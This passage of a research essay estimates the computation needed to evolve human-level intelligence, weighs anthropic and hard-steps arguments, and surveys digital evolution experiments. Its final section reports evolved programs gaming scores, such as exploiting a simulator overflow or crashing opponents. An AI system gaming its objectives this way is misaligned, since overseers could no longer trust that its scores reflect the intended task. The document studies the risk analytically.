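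When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the most powerful supercomputer was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace adds about fifteen orders of magnitude, only just enough to reach the bottom of the printed range. They concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach. The case for evolving intelligence therefore depended on how much a cleverly designed search could reduce the computation, and they thought a reduction of as much as thirty orders of magnitude might be needed.

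### Cotra's 10^41

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report forecasting when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She compared the task with six biological quantities, and all the brain activity in evolutionary history serves as the upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the multiplication behind her figure:

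10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^4 is her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm. If seven billion people each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, together they perform 7 × 10^24, nearly as much as the 10^25 she assumes for the whole animal population. She still took the worm as typical because there were far fewer humans for most of the past, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now.

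The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure amounts to about 33 FLOP per second per neuron. Her 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, roughly a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. Her total is near the bottom of their range mainly because she assigns so little computation to each neuron. Simulating every neuron with the full Hodgkin–Huxley model would raise her total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

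A different method estimates computation from energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and so limits how much ordinary computation a given amount of energy can support. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt describe, starts with Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase 10^47 bits at 3 kelvin. He then lowers this figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems don't run at the limit, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

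Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of actual bodies instead of the theoretical limit. If all that energy did as much computing per joule as a human brain does, the total would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP. At the efficiency of a whole human body, it would be 2 × 10^40. They treat both figures as upper limits because they expect the average organism to be less efficient. Their work is an unpolished draft from a two-month part-time project, but it is a useful check because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the number of worms.

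The check covers only how much computing animals could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how much energy a simulation of evolution might need.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's multiplication includes only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that natural selection also needed an environment. Nature supplied that environment, but a computer search would have to simulate it.

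The added computation depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated environment is. Sempere's examples include the block-based video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere, which needs about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 worms, and a weather model contains no animals, so these figures are best treated as lower bounds.

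At the other extreme, a blogger called meanderingmoose based his estimate on the number of atoms. He multiplied 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to include other organisms and their surroundings, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP per atom is much too low and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. They also spent about 15 hours looking for the coarsest world that could still produce intelligence, but made no progress.

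A commenter on *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* estimated how much computation could go to simulating the environment. If the brains take 10^25 FLOP per second of simulated time, the environment can take another 4 × 10^24 without noticeably changing the total. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets nearly 10^10 FLOP per second, and each ten-by-ten-metre square gets about 10^12, roughly the power of a high-end graphics card. That should be enough for a very detailed game world. Divided among 10^21 worms, though, the same computation gives each only a few thousand FLOP per second. Giving every worm its own graphics card would raise the anchor to about 10^48 FLOP, but the commenter doubted that the worms needed that much.

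Sempere wasn't sure about the division into squares, since creatures and objects would keep crossing the borders. The computers running neighbouring squares would have to exchange data constantly, and the delays could make the project take decades however many chips it had. The commenter eventually granted that the environment might add a few orders of magnitude to the computation needed, but thought this mattered only to people using the anchor to estimate a date.

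The better reply is that the search need not copy Earth's environment. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that mimics nature most closely. A designer could build a much simpler one that rewards abstract reasoning and gives no advantage to fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Cotra makes a similar argument in her report. She notes that game-playing programs and the games they played were using comparable amounts of computation, and suggests that some abstract mathematical environments might take very little computation to run yet be rich enough for very intelligent agents. She said she was not confident about this.

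This reply rules out the 10^60 figure, since animals evolved by reacting to things they could sense, and they can't sense single atoms. It doesn't show that a simulated world needing little compute would be enough, because nobody has yet produced general intelligence in one. Such a world would also affect what evolves, since a planner that evolved on mathematical puzzles would know very little about people.

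### Computers a trillion times faster

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, started with an amount of computation and asked what people could build with it. ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude.) He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and that people had until the end of 2020 to use them, with the ideas of those years. Leading AI projects such as GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP, so their counterparts in this scenario would use about 10^35.

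One of the five projects he describes is "Crystal Nights", named after a short story by Greg Egan, a plan to find the missing ingredient of intelligence by evolving it. The team builds a planet-sized virtual world with good but imperfect physics and fills it with primitive creatures that have varied bodies and minds. The creatures' genomes are libraries of code, and they swap pieces of it when they reproduce. The world then runs for up to a billion simulated years.

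Cotra estimates that repeating natural evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, but the project's budget is 10^35, so its search must be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggests several ways the team might achieve this. It could start with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually. It could give creatures traits that no real animal has, such as coming back to life after death or passing trained parts of their brains to their offspring, and reduce the energy that big brains need. It could also prevent wasteful competition, such as for larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck. Finally, it could place monoliths in the landscape that give food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle. He compares this last idea to dog breeding, which changed wolves far faster than natural selection did.

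Kokotajlo gives a figure only for the head start, which might save one or two orders of magnitude. The other four or five rest on a guess that evolution is "pretty dumb". The monoliths also move the project from the ecosystem setting towards the breeder setting, because people now decide much of what counts as success.

A second project in the post also contains an evolutionary search, but it begins with trained AI. The team trains a language model with 10^17 parameters and combines many calls to it into a "bureaucracy", an arrangement in which some calls split a task into parts and others carry the parts out. It runs 50,000 different bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keeps the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations:

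50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 6 × 10^17 FLOP per call ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

One reader pointed out that running a model takes two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), not six, and that the calculation allows only one token per call, far too few for a call to do anything useful. The first correction lowers the estimate and the second raises it, probably by more. The candidates in this search include planning agents from the start, so the computation it needs is a poor guide to how much it would take to evolve a planner from nothing.

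Kokotajlo put the chance that the scenario would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020 at 90%, and later lowered it to 80%. These figures cover all five projects together, not Crystal Nights alone. A reviewer complained that the examples describe the inputs and leave readers to assume that the results would be impressive. No one knows what even fifty thousand generations would produce. Kokotajlo agreed that a post about outcomes would be valuable and hoped someone would write one.

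The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more concrete doubt about a project to search for working settings of a simulated human brain. Simulating the 302 neurons of a nematode for a day, for 100 generations of 100 brains, takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and costs about three dollars. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a convincing worm this way. He expected such projects to fail on details that nobody had specified, such as how to connect the neurons or supply sensory input, and a search that tried every option would soon run out of budget. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard, neuron for neuron, because their genes could specify each of the 302 neurons separately, which is impossible with billions. That may be right, but Shah's point applies just as well to Crystal Nights, because a lack of computation was not what stopped people from evolving a good worm.

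An aerospace engineer doubted that anyone could build a virtual world close enough to the real one. Kokotajlo replied that the world only has to be complex in the right ways, not accurate, and that the programmers in Egan's story deliberately invent simpler physics. The engineer found this reasonable, since people are good at video games whose physics differ from the real world's.

### The distance from present training runs

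According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, the largest known training run is that of the language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. Cotra's anchor is 14.3 orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's total, a gap that would close in about 20 years at the present rate. The table repeats this calculation for other totals. The calculation is simple arithmetic, not a forecast by Epoch.

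| Total to reach (FLOP) | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at fivefold growth | Years at sixfold to fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35, Kokotajlo's budget | 8.3 | 12 | 11 to 14 |
| 3 × 10^38, the printed minimum of Shulman and Bostrom | 11.8 | 17 | 15 to 20 |
| 10^41, Cotra's anchor | 14.3 | 20 | 18 to 24 |
| 10^45, Erdil's energy estimate | 18.3 | 26 | 24 to 30 |
| 3 × 10^51, the maximum of Shulman and Bostrom | 24.8 | 35 | 32 to 41 |

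At this rate, computation grows tenfold about every 17 months, so even if the target is wrong by a factor of ten billion, the date changes by only about fifteen years. If a company has secretly trained a model with ten times the computation of Grok 4, every date comes 17 months earlier. If computation grew only as fast as hardware improved in Shulman and Bostrom's day, tenfold every 6.7 years, Cotra's anchor would be 96 years away.

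However, growth can't continue at the present rate for anywhere near 20 years, because some of its sources will run out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027. A developer can also use a larger share of existing chips, but the gain from that is limited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so even taking over all the rest would multiply its capacity by ten at most.

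After that, more computation requires more chips. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the chips sold through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so all of them running at full speed for a year would manage about 6 × 10^29 FLOP. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach this total in under five years and still be eleven orders of magnitude short of Cotra's anchor. The capacity of the largest data centres has lately doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Even if that pace could last, reaching the anchor would take 28 years instead of 20.

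Power sets a harder limit. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Running at its peak, it would take more than four trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. It would use about 1.6 × 10^29 joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 40,000 years.

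Better chips will reduce this figure, but not without limit. In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Vasco Grilo calculated that 10^35 FLOP would need at least 2.8 times the electricity the world generated in 2022, assuming each FLOP erases a million bits. On the same assumption, Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP would take 2.8 million years of the world's electricity. Chips that erase only 1,000 bits per FLOP would cut this to 2,800 years. The trend line crosses 10^41 FLOP in the 2040s, but no one is likely to have enough power for a search of that size then. An evolutionary search for human-level intelligence becomes practical only if it needs far less computation than evolution did.

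### A loose upper bound, and what a designer could skip

Forecasters treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound rather than a prediction, because evolution produced human intelligence without being directed toward it, and engineers who understand something about search and learning should need no more computation than evolution used. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% among her six, and by Kokotajlo's reading her overall median was about 10^35 FLOP, a million times lower than the anchor. The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn cut the weight to 3% because he considers evolutionary algorithms very inefficient.

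The bound is loose, and the true requirement could be higher. Simulating the environment might take more computation than simulating the brains. Erdil thinks that allowing for luck in our own evolution could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report, adds that evolution searched a space of brain designs that nobody knows how to specify. A project that searched a poorer space might fail however much computation it used. A search might find a crow-level planner with much less computation than human-level intelligence would require, but such a planner would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

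Still, most of the adjustments point downwards, because natural evolution was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe several kinds of waste:

- Most selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, have spent hundreds of millions of years adapting to each other.
- Brains use energy and take time to mature, so a cleverer animal often left fewer offspring. In a very dangerous place, few animals lived long enough for learning to pay off.
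- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and evolution has no way to use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- Species get stuck at designs that no small change improves. A person could notice this and loosen the selection for a while, or set a series of tasks that get harder by small steps.
- Nature tests an animal over its whole life. A designed test might need far less, and one that took a thousandth of a lifetime would save three orders of magnitude by itself.

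No one knows how large the total saving would be. The individual savings overlap, so it would be wrong to estimate them separately and multiply. Shulman and Bostrom say the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 would reduce Cotra's anchor to 10^36 FLOP, which the current trend would reach in about 13 years if chips and power allowed. A saving of 10 would leave 10^31 FLOP, about six years away on the same condition. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about ten seconds. If common-sense ways of selecting candidates saved that much, someone would have evolved a human-level mind by now, so savings at the top of the range must depend on insights that no one has had yet.

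## Does human evolution show that the search would succeed?

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is based on Earth, the only planet where, as far as anyone knows, evolution has produced human-level intelligence. It is a fair guide to what a computer search needs only if evolution usually produces such intelligence when it has a planet and enough time. People can't infer that from their own existence, because of an observation selection effect. Everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where intelligence had evolved, whether that happened on half of all planets with life or on one in 10^1000.

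The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that, since blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it this century. Shulman and Bostrom answer that this follows only if intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, and that the existence of humans cannot establish that it wasn't.

Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, compares intelligence with sonar. The presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, people would probably find themselves on a planet without it. The presence of intelligence isn't evidence of the same kind, because nobody could live on a planet without intelligent life and notice that it was missing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* has a similar example. Every living person's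 ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9% of all species have died out. That record is no reason to expect the same luck in future.

If evolution succeeds on one Earth in a million, a project that reruns it should expect to need about a million runs, which raises the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. A million runs would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three million would give 95%. If evolution succeeds on one Earth in 10^1000, the evolution anchor is useless as an upper bound.

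### What a person can infer from existing

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of them knows the set-up and discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

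Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. She is certain to have a low number if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1% chance of one if it landed tails, so seeing a low number raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

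Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she sees the number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The low number exactly cancels this advantage, so she ends up at even odds.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, whereas under SIA it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers. A follower of SIA who starts out undecided between intelligence evolving on most planets and on one planet in 10^1000 should end up thinking the easy case 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion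 trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy case.

SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no aliens, and both facts would be surprising if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Advanced civilisations might also run computer simulations full of observers. Once simulations used most of the available resources, extra civilisations would add few observers, so SIA would give little extra weight to a universe with more of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could still evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

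That conclusion would be encouraging for a project to evolve intelligence, but SIA supports it with almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. People who reject SIA because they find this absurd have to look for evidence in Earth's history.

### Clever animals on other branches

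Under SSA, the useful evidence is what observers could have failed to find. They will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they might not find that anything like it also evolved in animals they don't descend from. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

Octopuses are the most striking case. Their last common ancestor with humans, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube,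 without any training. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Evolution got from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use several times on Earth, so getting that far probably took no extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom treat the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways lowers the total.

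But the luck could have come earlier. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, and all these animals inherited theirs from the same worm. That worm may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and many share control genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. The animals also share a planet whose geology and place in the solar system may be unusually favourable.

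The luck could equally have come later, between crow-level and human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can beat every human player and still be useless for anything else. The absence of a second species at the human level is only weak evidence of a barrier here, because the first species to get there may usually prevent a second. Humans have driven many species to extinction and already fill the role of dominant tool user.

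Of these possibilities, luck in geology matters least to someone planning a search, because a simulation doesn't need favourable geology. Luck in the design of the first neurons is more worrying, because a designer who leaves out some subtle property of real neurons may never get beyond worm-level intelligence. A barrier between crow-level and human-level intelligence would be the worst case, because the search would have to get past it without anything biologists can copy from simpler animals.

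### Why very unlikely steps look alike

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after much of Earth's habitable period had passed. Nobody can calculate how long intelligence should take to evolve on average, which could be far less than the lifetime of the Sun or far more. If the average were much shorter than Earth's habitable period, humans should probably have appeared much earlier. An average close to the habitable period would be a coincidence, because biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated. Carter therefore concluded that the average is much longer, and that intelligence evolves on only the very few planets where it happens to appear before the planet stops being habitable.

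In the "hard-steps" model, evolution must complete several steps in order, and each hard step would take longer on average than the planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. The following example is a smaller version of his.

A burglar has one hour to open two locks, one after the other. On average the first takes 10 hours and the second takes 1,000, so the chance of opening both in time is about 0.1 × 0.001 ÷ 2, or one in 20,000. Burglars who succeed spend an average of about 20 minutes on each lock and have about 20 minutes left over, even though the second lock is a hundred times harder. This is because either lock is about as likely to open in one minute of work as in any other, which makes every way of dividing the hour between the first lock, the second lock and the time left over about equally likely. Replacing the second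 lock with one that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer but leave these average times the same.

The same reasoning applies to any number of hard steps. If n hard steps are all completed within a period T, their completion times behave like n points scattered at random over that period. The average gap between steps is then T/(n + 1), and so is the average time left at the end. The chance that at least a fraction r of the period is left over is (1 − r)^n. This chance shrinks as n grows, so the time left over can limit how many hard steps there were.

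Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years out of a total of 5.5 billion, so r is 0.2. The table shows how often a planet that had produced intelligence would have at least that much time left.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets with at least as much time left as Earth | Average gap between steps (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.4 |
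| 5 | 33% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

Shulman thinks there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. If so, the human brain didn't take hundreds of extremely unlikely steps to evolve. But even a single step could be unlikely enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

Under the model, it is also unlikely that many hard steps happened recently. If there were five and the last was completed just now, the chance that any of the other four fell within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated is about half a per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step, which could still be human intelligence itself.

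Several things could make the count wrong. Tristan Cook called Hanson's later use of the remaining time problematic, and Hanson defended it in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. The model also leaves out luck that evolution gets only one chance at. Suppose that nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can evolve into a human brain, and the first design to arise crowds out the rest. Then almost every planet fails to produce a human brain, but the timing looks ordinary on the few that succeed.

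### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether evolution needed such luck in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They examine the five most often proposed candidate hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. In the fossil and chemical record, the gaps between these steps average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion that the hard-steps model gives for five steps.

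That match is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. On a single planet with five hard steps, the gaps would typically vary by about 0.8 billion years, but those on Earth vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion.

The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. One alternative explanation from Mills and colleagues is that some innovations may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and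 died out in the distant past, nobody today would be able to tell that it had happened a second time.

In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have stopped any later one from succeeding. Early life could have eaten or outcompeted new forms of life, and the oxygen it eventually released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Human intelligence may be another example, if our ancestors drove out other species that were close to evolving it.

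Mills and colleagues also have an explanation for why humans evolved so late. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much for only roughly the last 400 million years, about 9% of Earth's history. On this view, intelligence took billions of years because it had to wait for breathable air, not because it was improbable. Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason for such a delay.

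Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Geologists still disagree about whether low oxygen held back the first animals, and the rise in oxygen may itself have been unlikely. They propose testing their view by looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

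The argument that oxygen set the timing of evolution weakens Carter's case that intelligence is rare, but it also weakens the reassuring limit on the number of hard steps. If oxygen did set the timing, the billion years Earth has left to support life are much weaker evidence of how many unlikely steps came before. The rest of the argument mostly favours a computer search, because a programmer can give simulated creatures whatever they need from the start. Skipping the wait for oxygen would save little computation, though. The evolution anchor counts only about the last billion years, so starting 400 million years ago would cut it by a factor of 2.5.

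### How far the estimate moves

Multiplying the evolution anchor by a million for odds of one in a million assumes that only restarting the search can improve those odds. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* objected that one run N times as long is far more useful than N separate runs. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute this point to the AI researcher John Schulman, and the calculation that followed to Ege Erdil.

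If success requires N hard steps, the probability of success within a time T grows as T^N, as long as that probability remains small. With ten hard steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand (2^10) times as likely. A planet with N hard steps and a one-in-a-million chance of success therefore needs only about 10^(6/N) times as long to reach reasonable odds.

Erdil took his odds from Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand across space and change what they reach. In the model, these civilisations begin about a billion light years apart, and a region that size contains around 10^20 planets. This suggests that each planet has about a one in 10^20 chance of producing such a civilisation over 10 billion years. If there are ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long would bring the chance close to even, so the correction is a factor of 100 instead of 10^20. The table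 applies the same formula to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

| Hard steps | Total if one planet in a million succeeds (FLOP) | Total if one planet in 10^20 succeeds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^47 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^44 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 10^43 | 10^47.7 |
| 6 | 10^42 | 10^44.3 |
| 10 | 10^41.6 | 10^43 |

At the same odds, more hard steps mean a smaller correction, because extra time makes each step more likely. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and that Erdil concluded the evolution anchor should increase by zero to six orders of magnitude. That puts the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

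The argument for no increase is that everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years or so, too quickly to include a hard step. If a hard step had begun with the apes and could have finished at any time in the 1.1 billion years that remained, it had only about a 1% chance of finishing in the first 10 million. But if any clever mammal could have taken the step, it would have begun much earlier, and its timing would not be surprising. Erdil was unsure whether the important part of intelligence really is so recent.

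The upper limit is weaker still, because it depends on Hanson's model of aliens that nobody has observed. Erdil pointed out that in an infinite universe the true odds could be arbitrarily small. A longer run also doesn't help if a one-time event goes badly, for example if the early nervous system can't evolve into anything better. However, the odds of one in 10^20 cover every step from the origin of life onwards, so a search that starts with working neurons needs a correction only for the luck that came after them. Six extra orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable allowance, but nobody can show that it is enough.

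### One attempt and many

None of this settles how likely an accident is, because a result that is improbable on each attempt can be probable over many. If the odds are one in a million per attempt, a thousand attempts give a 0.1% chance of at least one success, while ten million make it practically certain. Long odds may only delay a team that wants to evolve intelligence, because it will keep trying after a failure. But someone who wants a better wing will stop once the wing is good enough, which may be before any optimiser appears by accident.

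Repeated full reruns of evolution are little cause for alarm, because a thousand would take 10^44 FLOP and there isn't enough power for even one. Smaller searches are far more numerous, but the odds for a planet with a billion years of evolution can't be used to estimate the odds for a search that lasts a few days.

Repeated attempts also tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence is easy enough to evolve that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is practically impossible to evolve this way. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success overall. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. The actual chance is just under 50%, because more attempts don't help in the impossible case. Artificial evolution has so far tended to stall, and if every search stalls for the same reason, running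 more of them won't help.

People running a search can save their progress, which evolution on separate planets cannot do. Suppose success needs two lucky steps, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Both steps would have to happen on the same planet, so evolution would need about a million attempts, each on a separate planet. A team that saves a copy after the first step can start every later run from there, and needs only about 2,000 attempts in all. This works only if the team can recognise the first step when it happens.

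## What have evolutionary systems produced so far?

Nobody has run an evolutionary search anywhere near the size of the evolution anchor, but researchers have evolved programs, circuits and simulated creatures for decades, and the results have often surprised them. Some candidates scored well in ways the experimenters never intended, which is called exploitation. In other experiments, programs began to copy themselves although nobody had written them to do so. An inner optimiser would matter most to the argument about accidental planners, but none of the experiments below produced a clear case of one, and most had little chance of doing so.

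### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described an ecosystem of programs called Tierra. It ran in a block of computer memory, the "soup", which held 60,000 machine instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put a single copy into the soup. Each new copy received a small share of processor time, and random errors altered some of the copies. When the soup filled up, the system removed old programs to make room.

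Changing one instruction in an ordinary program nearly always breaks it, so Ray designed a machine language, with only 32 instructions, whose programs could survive mutation. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern instead of an exact address, and the system looked for the nearest matching pattern in the soup. Programs could write only in their own block of memory, but they could run their neighbours' code.

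Parasites soon appeared in Tierra, though nobody had programmed them. Each was a shortened program that had lost its copying instructions. When it reached the point where copying should begin, the system found the matching pattern inside a neighbour, and the parasite used the neighbour's code to reproduce. Some hosts then evolved immunity. Hyper-parasites later evolved and diverted the parasites' processor time to making copies of themselves. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he'd had no idea the system would produce all these types.

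The parasites in Tierra exploited Ray's jumping rule in a way he hadn't planned, although there was no score for them to cheat. Ray wrote the self-copying into the first program himself. A parasite is not an inner optimiser, because it runs a fixed series of instructions and would run the same series even if its neighbour's code didn't help it copy itself.

The programs also tended to get smaller. In one overnight run of more than 1,500 generations, with a population of 300 to 1,000 programs, self-copiers shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. According to Messenger, the 22-instruction program reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. Programs of over 23,000 instructions also appeared, but the larger sizes quickly died out. Short programs have a large advantage when success depends only on being copied, which works against planners because they would have to be long.

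### Avida and the value of stepping stones

Avida resembles Tierra, but its programs can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how complicated abilities evolve, and published the results as *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*. Each population held 3,600 self-copying programs, which were rewarded for performing any of nine logical operations on binary numbers they received. The hardest, "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, so a program has to build "equals" by using that instruction several times. The shortest solution the researchers could write by hand took 19 steps.

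Programs that performed one of the simplest operations ran twice as fast, while those that performed "equals" ran 32 times as fast. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations (46%) contained programs that could do "equals". In another 50 populations, only "equals" earned a reward, and none evolved it. The true success rate without rewards for simpler operations could still be as high as 6%, but that is far below the 46% seen with them.

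The first programs to perform "equals" differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations, some of which were harmful when they first appeared. No particular simpler operation was essential, so populations evolved the ability in different ways.

This is the clearest experimental support for the point about reachability. The space of programs always contained "equals", and the reward for it was always large, but the search didn't find it without rewards for intermediate steps. For planning, nobody would need to arrange such rewards, because a varied world might reward memory, then prediction, then the comparison of options. But in Avida the researchers arranged the rewards and got the result they were hoping for. It shows no exploitation, and a program that performs "equals" does fixed arithmetic without weighing alternatives.

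### Solutions nobody asked for

Stories about evolved cheats used to spread mainly by word of mouth, because experimenters treated the cheats as bugs to fix. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90, and published 32. They sorted these into four groups: scoring rules that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution found and used, results better than anyone had expected, and results that resembled living things.

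Several of the best-known cases involve simulated bodies. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed over the ground, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. In another experiment, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed it couldn't walk without any foot contact, but one evolved gait flipped the robot onto its back and moved it along on its elbows.

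Other candidates exploited the software. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake an aircraft as it landed, with a score that penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some controllers applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These controllers earned perfect scores, although the landing would have destroyed the plane. In a five-in-a-row contest on an unlimited board, one evolved player made moves at extremely distant positions. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board and crashed.

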